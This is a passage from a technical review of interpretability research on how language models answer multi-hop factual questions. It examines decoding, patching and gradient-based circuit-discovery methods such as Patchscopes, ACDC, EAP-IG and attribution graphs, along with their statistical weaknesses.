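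| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge appears on average in lower layers than the answer. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model resolves the first hop at the first entity, moves the result through the middle layers to the last token, and resolves the second hop there.

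Patchscopes decoded the right answer from the last token in between a third and two thirds of the questions the model got wrong. Either the model often has the answer and then outputs something else, or Patchscopes sometimes produces the answer when the vector doesn't contain it. The second explanation is quite possible, because Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three texts each time, which gave a 32-layer model 96 chances to name the entity. They also suggest that failures happen because the bridge appears too late. The averages support this in four of the six models, by 0.2 to 3 layers, and point slightly the other way in the other two.

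For the middle stage, they blocked attention from the last token to the first entity in windows of seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the answer changed. They report finding critical information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, but this range counts a question if any one of three methods gives a positive result. The other two methods were looking for the bridge among the words promoted by individual layer updates at the last token, and running Patchscopes there. With Patchscopes alone, they found the bridge at the last token in 34% to 75% of the correct cases. The pooled figures therefore don't show how often blocking attention changed the answer. The methods also test different claims. A successful block shows that the model needed some information from the first entity's position, which could be the word "Imagine" itself, while decoding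 shows that John Lennon was readable at the last token.

### Giving the model a second pass

If the second hop fails because the bridge arrives after the layers that store the relevant fact, moving the bridge to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave it more layers to pass through. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

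These rates are easy to misread because a question counted as rescued if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 496 attempts would succeed 39% of the time. The 100% score on questions the model already got right has the same weakness, because one patch that leaves the answer unchanged is enough.

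Luck probably doesn't explain all of the successes, though. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the last token mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as the theory predicts. Comparing these results with the same number of patches from unrelated prompts would show how much of the rescue rate is due to chance. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work.

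Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried something similar with Vicuna 13B. They moved the result of the first hop into the position of the second hop's subject. Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, but they tested only 46 questions and again counted a question as correct if any pair of layers succeeded.

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) examined the failures more closely and only partly agree with the theory. They reworded some of Biran's questions in the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared three candidates in LLaMA 2 7B: the right answer, the bridge (Mozart's mother), and the person reached by skipping the first relation (Mozart's own spouse). Across 568 questions about people, the right answer ranked first in 52.3% and the bridge in 42.4%. They also found factual knowledge in the deep layers, so a late bridge doesn't entirely rule out the second hop. In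 the failures, information about the bridge reaches the last token at around layer 28, and the few remaining layers raise the score of the right answer but raise that of the bridge even more.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also found that late layers matter in two-hop questions. It scored the parts of GPT-2 Large on 100 questions and found high-scoring MLPs in layers 0–10 and 17–22, and both high-scoring heads and MLPs in layers 29–35. The scores show which parts the answer is sensitive to, but not what those parts compute.

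### A small model built to test the theory

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides the cleanest evidence for the idea that the second hop happens in layers that lack the necessary fact. Its eight-layer model learned 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. Training also included two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only as single facts.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the larger group. When only the first fact came from the smaller group, it answered more than 80% correctly. When the second fact came from the smaller group, accuracy stayed near zero, even though the model could recall that fact on its own.

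The logit lens suggested why. In the final model, the bridge entity was clearly readable by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. Above layer 5, the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation. The experimenters then replaced the layer-5 bridge vector with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. This usually made the model answer incorrectly early in training but usually didn't later, and the change came at about the same time as the improvement on new questions. Evidently, the model had learned one common format for each entity, and the second hop used it.

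Blocking attention gave the most direct evidence. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6–8 brought accuracy close to zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect. Recall of single facts instead depended on attention to the entity in the lower layers and hardly at all on that attention in the upper layers. So during training on single facts, the upper layers only had to output a result that the lower layers had already retrieved. Training on two-hop questions led the upper layers to retrieve a second fact, but only for facts in the larger group.

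A successful repair supports this diagnosis. The experimenters made the upper half of the network share its parameters with the lower half, so that facts stored for the first hop were also available for the second. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact came from the smaller group, and to 84% where both did. On questions drawn from real-world data, the corresponding scores were 79% and 66%. The decoding, intervention and repair results all agree, which is much stronger support than decoding alone. However, the model is small and its questions follow a very regular format, whereas the large models Biran and colleagues studied had far more varied training.

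### Longer questions can show the answer first

The results change when the questions get longer. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied the same Patchscopes procedure to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. If a model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable in a lower layer than the final answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3, with the bridge read at the subject and the answer at the last token. The last two columns cover only the questions where both were readable.

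| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Answer appeared first | Bridge appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% | 57.4% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% | 41.1% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% | 19.8% |

The study reports no inversion in two-hop questions. This is true on average, but by its own counts the answer appears first in more than a third of individual cases. Those cases may not mean much, because the answer would come first nearly half the time if the two layers were drawn at random from the same range. The two-hop figure is below that rate and the three-hop figure is close to it, so only the four-hop result clearly needs an explanation.

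Even that result depends on how the decoded texts are filtered. Patchscopes often produces random text when it reads early layers, and random text tends to mention common places, some of which will happen to be the answer. Keeping only the 10% of texts most similar to the question shrank the four-hop gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when texts were ranked across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 when they were ranked within each question. GPT-J shows no such inversion on four-hop questions, where its first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and its final answer at layer 9.5.

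*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the pattern with its recall-and-extract account, in which the MLPs of the lower layers recall many related facts at once. Recall builds up from layer to layer at one position, and also from token to token as more of the question becomes available. By the last token, the wording alone may have brought up the final answer, even if the model hasn't worked out every bridge. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts what is relevant. The study writes the answer's probability as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

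$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{hops})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{hops}) + P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{direct})$$

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.6 and yields the answer 80% of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and yields it 30% of the time. The total probability of the answer is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, and direct recall supplies a fifth of it. The formula allows for a hop-by-hop circuit, but not as the only route.

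### What decoding order can rule out

Biran's account and the recall-and-extract account both rely on the layer where an entity first becomes readable, but that layer is an unreliable measure of when the model first represents the entity. The model may represent Texas several layers before Patchscopes can decode it, and Patchscopes may produce Austin before the model represents it. Either error can reverse the apparent order of the steps.

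If all the readings are correct and the answer to a four-hop question is present at the last token by layer 4, the strict claim that the answer never becomes available before the bridge is false. The model's output could still depend on working through the bridges. The model could form an early guess of Austin, then compute the answer through the bridges and output the result of that computation. A decoder would read the same word from the early guess and the later computation, so it can't show which of them determined the output.

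The study's interventions were meant to settle this, but their results don't fit the decoding results very well. The experimenters replaced activations in the clean run with activations from a run with a noisy subject. In GPT-J, changing early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than changing the subject. In Llama 3 it did much less. So early activity at the end of the prompt matters more in the model without the four-hop inversion than in the model with it. The damage also doesn't show that the affected vectors contained the answer, since they might have contained the subject's name.

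A better experiment would replace the bridge and track both signals. If the final output changes to match the new bridge while the early reading at the last token stays the same, the hop-by-hop route determines the output and the early answer does not. If the output still matches the early reading, direct recall determines it. For now, *Layer-Order Inversion* gives good reason not to assume that a four-hop question has four stages in successive layers, but it is weak evidence against ordered computation itself.

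### From layers to individual heads

Layers are a coarse unit, since a model like Llama 3.1 70B has 64 attention heads in each of its 80. *Bridge Routing Heads* looks for the particular heads that carry the bridge entity towards the answer, in that model and in Qwen 2.5 72B, across five languages. It compares three kinds of question:

- **First hop:** What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? (Canada)
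- **Two hops:** What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? (Ottawa)
- **Second hop:** What is the capital of Canada? (Ottawa)

The researchers estimate how much each head matters for each kind of question from the gradient of the model's error. They convert the estimates to $z$-scores, which measure how far a head is above or below the average head, and combine them:

$$\text{score}(h) = z_{\text{first}} + z_{\text{two}} - z_{\text{second}}$$

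The idea is that a head involved in chaining should matter when the model has to infer Canada, and shouldn't matter when the question supplies it. Three imaginary heads show what the formula rewards:

| What the head does | First | Two | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps find Harper's country | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Moves a country to the last token, whether inferred or given | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
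| Helps find a country's capital | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The method scores a head highest if it works on the first hop. A head that only routes countries to where they are used scores lower, because it is also needed for the second-hop question. The name "bridge routing heads" may therefore be misleading for some of the heads the method selects.

After scoring the heads, the researchers replaced each candidate's output with its average and kept the heads whose replacement made the answer worse. This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that are used in all five languages, out of 5,120 in each model. Llama's are mostly in layers 14–38, and Qwen's are mostly around layers 47–57. Ablating the whole group did 39 to 89 times as much damage as ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. On Korean questions, for example, it cut Llama's typical probability for the right answer from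 about 49% to 6%. The models clearly need these heads to answer two-hop questions, but the test included no other kind of question, so it can't show whether the heads combine the hops or just perform the first one.

Smaller groups of heads serve a single language. The study stresses how little these groups overlap, but some contain only eight or nine heads, and random groups that small would rarely overlap either. In Qwen, the Korean group has 87 heads and the Chinese group has 38. Their reported overlap works out to 11 shared heads, where chance would give fewer than one, so the two groups seem partly shared rather than separate.

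The evidence that these heads carry the bridge is weaker than the evidence that they matter. The researchers used Patchscopes only on the language-specific heads, and they decoded the whole layer's vector instead of the head's own output, so a head could pass because something else in its layer or an earlier one had written the bridge. A head also needed only one successful text to pass. When the researchers required at least three, Llama's Korean group fell from eight heads to one, and its Chinese and Spanish groups had no heads left.

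The researchers also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but got wrong in another language. This fixed 37% to 52% of the failures in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, depending on the language. Doubling random heads fixed about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. The researchers applied the same intervention to every question, so these figures, unlike the back-patching rates, don't benefit from a search for a setting that happens to work. The intervention also caused errors on about 10% of the questions Llama had previously answered correctly, and about 13% for Qwen.

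## Scoring edges with patching and gradients

Researchers score the edges between components to find out which head passes its result to which, because a list of important heads doesn't show this. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers of 20 heads, has about 811,000 of these edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small.

Ideally, an edge's score is its effect on the logit difference $M$, meaning the fall in $M$ when this one edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt:

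$$\text{effect}(e) = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{clean, with } e \text{ corrupted})$$

Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes one forward pass per edge. For 100 questions in GPT-2 Large, that would be about 81 million passes, so faster methods estimate the effects instead.

### Path patching

Suppose head A writes "Texas" at the "Dallas" position, and head B, in a later layer, moves the state to the final position. Ordinary activation patching replaces A's output for every component that reads it, so the result mixes all the routes from A to the answer. A might affect B directly, or it might affect an MLP whose output B then reads. Path patching separates these routes:

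1. Run the model on the Dallas and Oakland prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the Dallas prompt again with A's output from the Oakland run, holding every other component at its Dallas value. Save the input that B now receives.
3. Run the Dallas prompt once more, give B the saved input, and let everything after B respond normally.

Because the residual stream is a sum, simple arithmetic can replace the second step. Leaving out normalisation, B's new input is

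$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B + (z_A' - z_A)$$

where $z_A$ and $z_A'$ are A's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Each edge then costs one run.

Suppose corrupting A's output everywhere lowers the logit difference by 3, while corrupting only the edge from A to B lowers it by 0.5 and corrupting only the edge from A to the MLP lowers it by 2. Most of A's influence would then go through the MLP, and a diagram with a single arrow from A to B would omit the more important route. The separate effects needn't add up to 3, because later components don't respond linearly. Some versions of path patching hold only the other heads fixed and let the MLPs respond, which makes the route through the MLP part of A's "direct" effect on B.

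Even the strict version isolates only the connection between A and B; B's changed output still reaches the answer by every available route. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alters one complete path from the input embeddings to the logits. The method worked well on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, but it was only moderately better than choosing edges at random on the same task in Qwen 2.5 and on arithmetic in Llama 3.1.

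### Automated search

ACDC, the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns patching into a search. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and checks how much further the model's output distribution moves from the original. If $H$ is the current circuit and $D$ is its KL divergence from the full model, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

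$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. A removed edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search, and the edges that survive form the circuit.

This also takes one forward pass per edge, and the passes have to run in order because each test depends on the earlier removals. That dependence helps when edges are redundant. If two edges both deliver "Texas" and either one is enough, corrupting each alone has no effect, so a method that scores edges separately gives both a zero. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because corrupting it now has an effect. However, the order of testing decides which edge survives, and the finished circuit doesn't show that there were two. Small losses can also accumulate, since a thousand removals that each add a loss slightly below $\tau$ may together add nearly $1{,}000\tau$.

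Testing every edge is easy in a small model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a two-layer transformer that predicts the next state in a random sequence. They treated each attention layer as one block with separate query, key and value inputs, which leaves only about two dozen edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average and measured the change in output. Models restricted to slightly altered versions of the resulting circuits kept much of their performance.

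### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. It uses a backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, to get the slope of $M$ with respect to every component's input. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by a known amount, so multiplying that amount by the slope gives an estimate of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u')^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

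For example, if the two outputs of $u$ differ by (2, −1) and the slope at $v$ is (0.5, −0.4), the score is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, a predicted fall of 1.4 in the logit difference. Scoring all the edges in the graph takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. It can fail badly when the function flattens out, a problem known as saturation. Take

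$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

with a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0. This function rises with a slope of 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and is flat from then on.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | $f(2) - f(0)$ | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

Saturation is a particular concern for attention because the softmax flattens out when a head puts almost all its attention on one word. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on "Dallas" and 0.01 on one other word, and the corrupted key would reverse those weights. The weight on "Dallas" would then change by 0.98. The slope at the clean value is only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the query-key score changes by 9.2, so the gradient predicts a change of about 0.09. EAP can therefore underrate the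 edges that make a head attend strongly to the right word.

### Averaging the gradient

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by measuring the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts and taking the average:

$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u')^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{step } k}$$

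Most studies use five steps. In the example above, they fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the score is 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1 than plain EAP's score of 0.

Mueller and colleagues distinguish two versions. The cheaper one blends the input embeddings of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each blend. The other blends the internal activations one layer at a time, so its cost also grows with the number of layers. For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the approximate costs are:

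| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 32,000 forward |
| ACDC | 32,000 forward, in sequence |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG on inputs, five steps | 5 forward and 5 backward, plus 2 forward to save the activations |
| EAP-IG on activations, five steps | 60 forward and 60 backward |

More steps don't guarantee an exact score in a real model. When the input moves in a straight line from Oakland to Dallas, an activation in layer 20 can follow a curved path between its two values, so the average slope may be wrong for that edge. The model also wasn't trained on embeddings halfway between two cities, which is a milder form of the problem with adding noise.

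One safeguard is to run exact patching on the highest-scoring edges. Checking the top 1% in GPT-2 Small takes about 325 runs per prompt pair. This catches edges whose gradient scores are too high, but it misses edges that wrongly scored near zero.

### Keeping token positions separate

Standard EAP sums an edge's scores over all token positions, which can merge different reasoning steps. In the Dallas problem, an edge might help look up the state at the "Dallas" position and also work against the right answer at the final position. If its scores are +3 and −3, they add up to zero and the edge is left out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at every position can also outrank one that is essential at a single position. Even if an edge helps with both steps and gets a high total, the total doesn't show that it contributed to two separate steps.

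Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured these distortions on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. They ranked the edges once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once using absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made the same way from different prompt samples differed by 3.9%. Lists based on total effects and peak effects differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between prompt samples.

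Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position and adds the attention edges that connect positions. A head at position $i$ gets three edges from each position $j$ that it can attend to, one each for the value, the key and the query. For the value edge, the method replaces only $v_j$ with its corrupted version. Using the attention formula from earlier, this gives

$$\text{score} = A_{ij}\,\big[W_O (v_j - v_j')\big]^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

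where $z_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. A head that ignores position $j$ has a weight $A_{ij}$ near zero, so this edge scores near zero too. The key and query edges show why the head attends where it does. For them, the method recomputes the softmax with the corrupted key or query and only then applies the gradient, which avoids the saturation inside the head that plain EAP suffers from.

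This works directly if every prompt has the same length and layout. For more varied prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year, and add up the scores within each span. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the spans, and it did better when they also told it which tokens mattered most to the model under study. On a task about the end year of a war, it put all four digits of the start year into one span without this information, but with it separated the century from the last two digits, as a human had.

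The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than the standard ones in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B. None of the tasks used multi-hop questions, but the method should suit them well because their two hops often depend on different words. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" and "Imagine's performer's spouse" would need separate analyses.

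### Two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* used EAP-IG with five integration steps to score the parts of GPT-2 Large on 100 two-hop questions. A typical clean prompt asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the corrupted prompt replaces him with Lionel Messi. Like the Oakland edit, this changes the results of both hops at once, so a high score doesn't show which result an edge carries.

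The study interprets the high-scoring MLPs in layers 0–10 as retrieving the first fact. It tentatively links those in layers 17–22 to combining the facts, and the heads and MLPs in layers 29–35 to further routing and processing. To see what the extra hop adds, it compared the circuits for two questions. One asks about the language associated with the developer of Crysis 2, and the other names the developer, Crytek, so it needs only the second hop. The components that appeared only in the two-hop circuit were concentrated in the middle and late layers. This fits the proposed roles, but it is one example, and the components could also be handling the longer prompt.

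The study then used exact activation patching on each head, restoring it at all token positions. It measured how much of the logit difference came back, once for the first hop alone, where the right output is Portugal, and once for the full question. Of the model's 720 heads, 54 restored at least 1% of the gap on one of the two:

| Type of head | Number | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge-dominant (more than twice the effect on the first-hop question) | 14 | 23 |
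| Answer-dominant (more than twice the effect on the full question) | 9 | 31 |
| Similar effects on both | 31 | not given |

When the researchers shuffled the labels of the bridge-dominant and answer-dominant heads, a gap of eight layers or more was rare ($p = 0.016$). This supports a difference in depth, but the label "bridge-dominant" can mislead. Portugal is the final output in the first-hop question, so a bridge-dominant head may simply help the model output a country. Restoring a head that carries Portugal towards the answer in the full question should help on that question too. The 31 heads that affect both questions are therefore at least as promising a place to look for the bridge as the 14 bridge-dominant heads.

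The best evidence that the circuits are useful comes from knowledge editing, the study's main purpose. The researchers taught GPT-2 Large new facts by fine-tuning only the weight matrices that the top-scoring edges connect. On 1,000 test cases, the edited model answered 67.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 39.3% after fine-tuning the whole graph and 15.1% after fine-tuning the same number of random edges. With only 100 to 300 edges, it still answered about 62% of the single-hop questions correctly but only about 25% of the four-hop ones, and accuracy levelled off above 2,000 edges. This suggests that using a new fact in a chain requires changing more of the network than recalling it alone. But the edges that work well for editing a fact may not be the ones the model normally uses for that step.

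Park and colleagues had less consistent results when they removed heads that EAP-IG had found in models trained to write out their reasoning. Removing the heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the first score fell by one problem and the second rose by four. Their prompt pairs contrasted the opening words of the reasoning model with those of the original model, so some of the heads may have had more to do with style than with solving problems.

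### How the methods compare

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, MIB, tests edge-scoring methods on four tasks: the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, it builds circuits from the top-scoring 0.1% of edges up to the full graph and measures their faithfulness $f$, the share of the model's performance that they reproduce. It then combines the results into two scores, where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit:

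$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means that the circuits perform well, while a low CMD means that they behave like the full model, whether or not it performs well. The table gives some of the CMD scores. Its last column is for a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and a perfect ranking of the edges would score 1 in that column.

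| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | John and Mary, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

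Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because its computational demands limited them to fewer examples. Exact patching also measures the effect of removing each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge separately, so this can't fully explain why they do better. Averaging the gradient helped a lot on the John and Mary task in Qwen, but on the harder science questions plain EAP had the best (lowest) score, at 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37.

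We can infer little about small circuits from the very low scores, because circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the range CMD integrates over. If a method's circuits reproduced nothing with 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.015. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is 325 edges, more than anyone could easily interpret.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for another reason. A method that correctly identifies edges working against the right answer will add them to its circuits early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens its score. The objection is fair if the goal is to rank edges by importance, but including those edges without the ones they counteract is a fault if the goal is a small circuit that behaves like the model.

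Later work has improved on some of these results. In the 2025 shared task reported by Arad and colleagues, one team averaged the scores from several methods and raised the CPR on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out opposing edges can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts and changed how it assembled the circuits. Its CMD matched or beat the baselines on several tasks but was worse than plain EAP's on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, at 0.45 compared with 0.09. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which modifies how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts. Compared with the original MIB baselines, RelP had the best CMD on three of the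 five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

MIB doesn't include ACDC, but Seth and colleagues do in their 2026 comparison of six methods. They used the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small and scored whole components instead of edges. Besides the methods above, they tested EAP-GP, which adapts the path it averages gradients along; IBCircuit, which trains a mask over the components; and CD-T, which tracks the relevant part of each activation forwards through the model. The two middle columns give the circuit's faithfulness when the other components are set to their corrupted values and to zero, respectively.

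| Method | Others corrupted | Others zeroed | Known heads found, of 15 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

ACDC took 50 times as long as EAP and did much worse, but the comparison is unfair to ACDC. It selects a variable number of edges, which Seth and colleagues had to convert into a fixed number of components, and they blame this conversion for the low scores. CD-T's results are more puzzling. Its circuit was faithful on both tests, but its top 15 components included 12 MLPs and none of the known heads.

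The advantage of averaging gradients also depended on the test. With the other components zeroed, EAP beat EAP-IG here, but EAP-IG did better when Seth and colleagues selected individual neurons and head channels in Llama 3.2 1B, scoring 0.24 to EAP's −0.35. The negative score means that EAP's circuit favored the right answer even less than the full model did on the corrupted prompt. When the other components were corrupted instead of zeroed, the same EAP circuit scored 0.89.

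### A task where EAP failed

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) studied how seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, close one to four open brackets in a line of code. In preliminary tests, EAP and similar approximations didn't produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so the researchers switched to exact activation patching, which takes more compute. They accepted only circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

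Saturated gradients could explain the failure, but the task may also be hard to reduce to a small circuit. Rai and colleagues found that the models add up contributions from many unreliable heads and neurons, most of which also raise the scores of wrong answers. The replacement method's search was also easier because it covered only attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit. A fair test would restrict EAP in the same way and compare the two methods' scores for each head.

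## Tracing steps through features and attention heads

A high score on the edge from an MLP to a later head shows that the head depends on the MLP, but not whether the MLP passes on "Texas", "Dallas" or something else. One MLP has many unrelated functions, so it is too coarse a unit to identify a reasoning step. An attribution graph is a finer diagram of one forward pass on one prompt. Its nodes are features such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones.

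### Replacing the MLPs with features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a second network that takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output using features, of which only a few are active at once. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat m^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ are

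$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat m^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

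Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, but not a very good copy. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two more changes for each prompt they study:

- They add back the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs. In the graph, these differences are error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
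- They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values from the original forward pass.

The first change makes the replacement's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. The second makes the influence of one feature on another linear, because a head with constant attention weights only multiplies what it reads by fixed matrices. The input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a plain sum of its incoming edges:

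$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 8, with 4 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 1 from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node (the numbers are invented). These shares are exact for the replacement model, but the original model could respond differently to any change. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is accurate only near the point of contact. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

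### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The second hop therefore combines the state with the request for its capital. The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips "Texas".

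They tested the graph in Claude itself by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Claude seems to process the place and the request for a capital along separate paths.

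Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California using features they had found by repeating the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so later parts of the model must have used the substituted state. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention. Since a strong enough intervention could override the memorised link, the swap doesn't show how much the original answer depends on the Texas features.

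Some of the other checks are easier to pass than they look. The interventions hold the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, and the model can respond only after that layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically, and they give most weight to changes in Claude's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also freeze attention during their interventions, so these tests can't show whether changing a feature would have made a head attend to different tokens.

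The Dallas prompt is also a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why a head looked at a particular word

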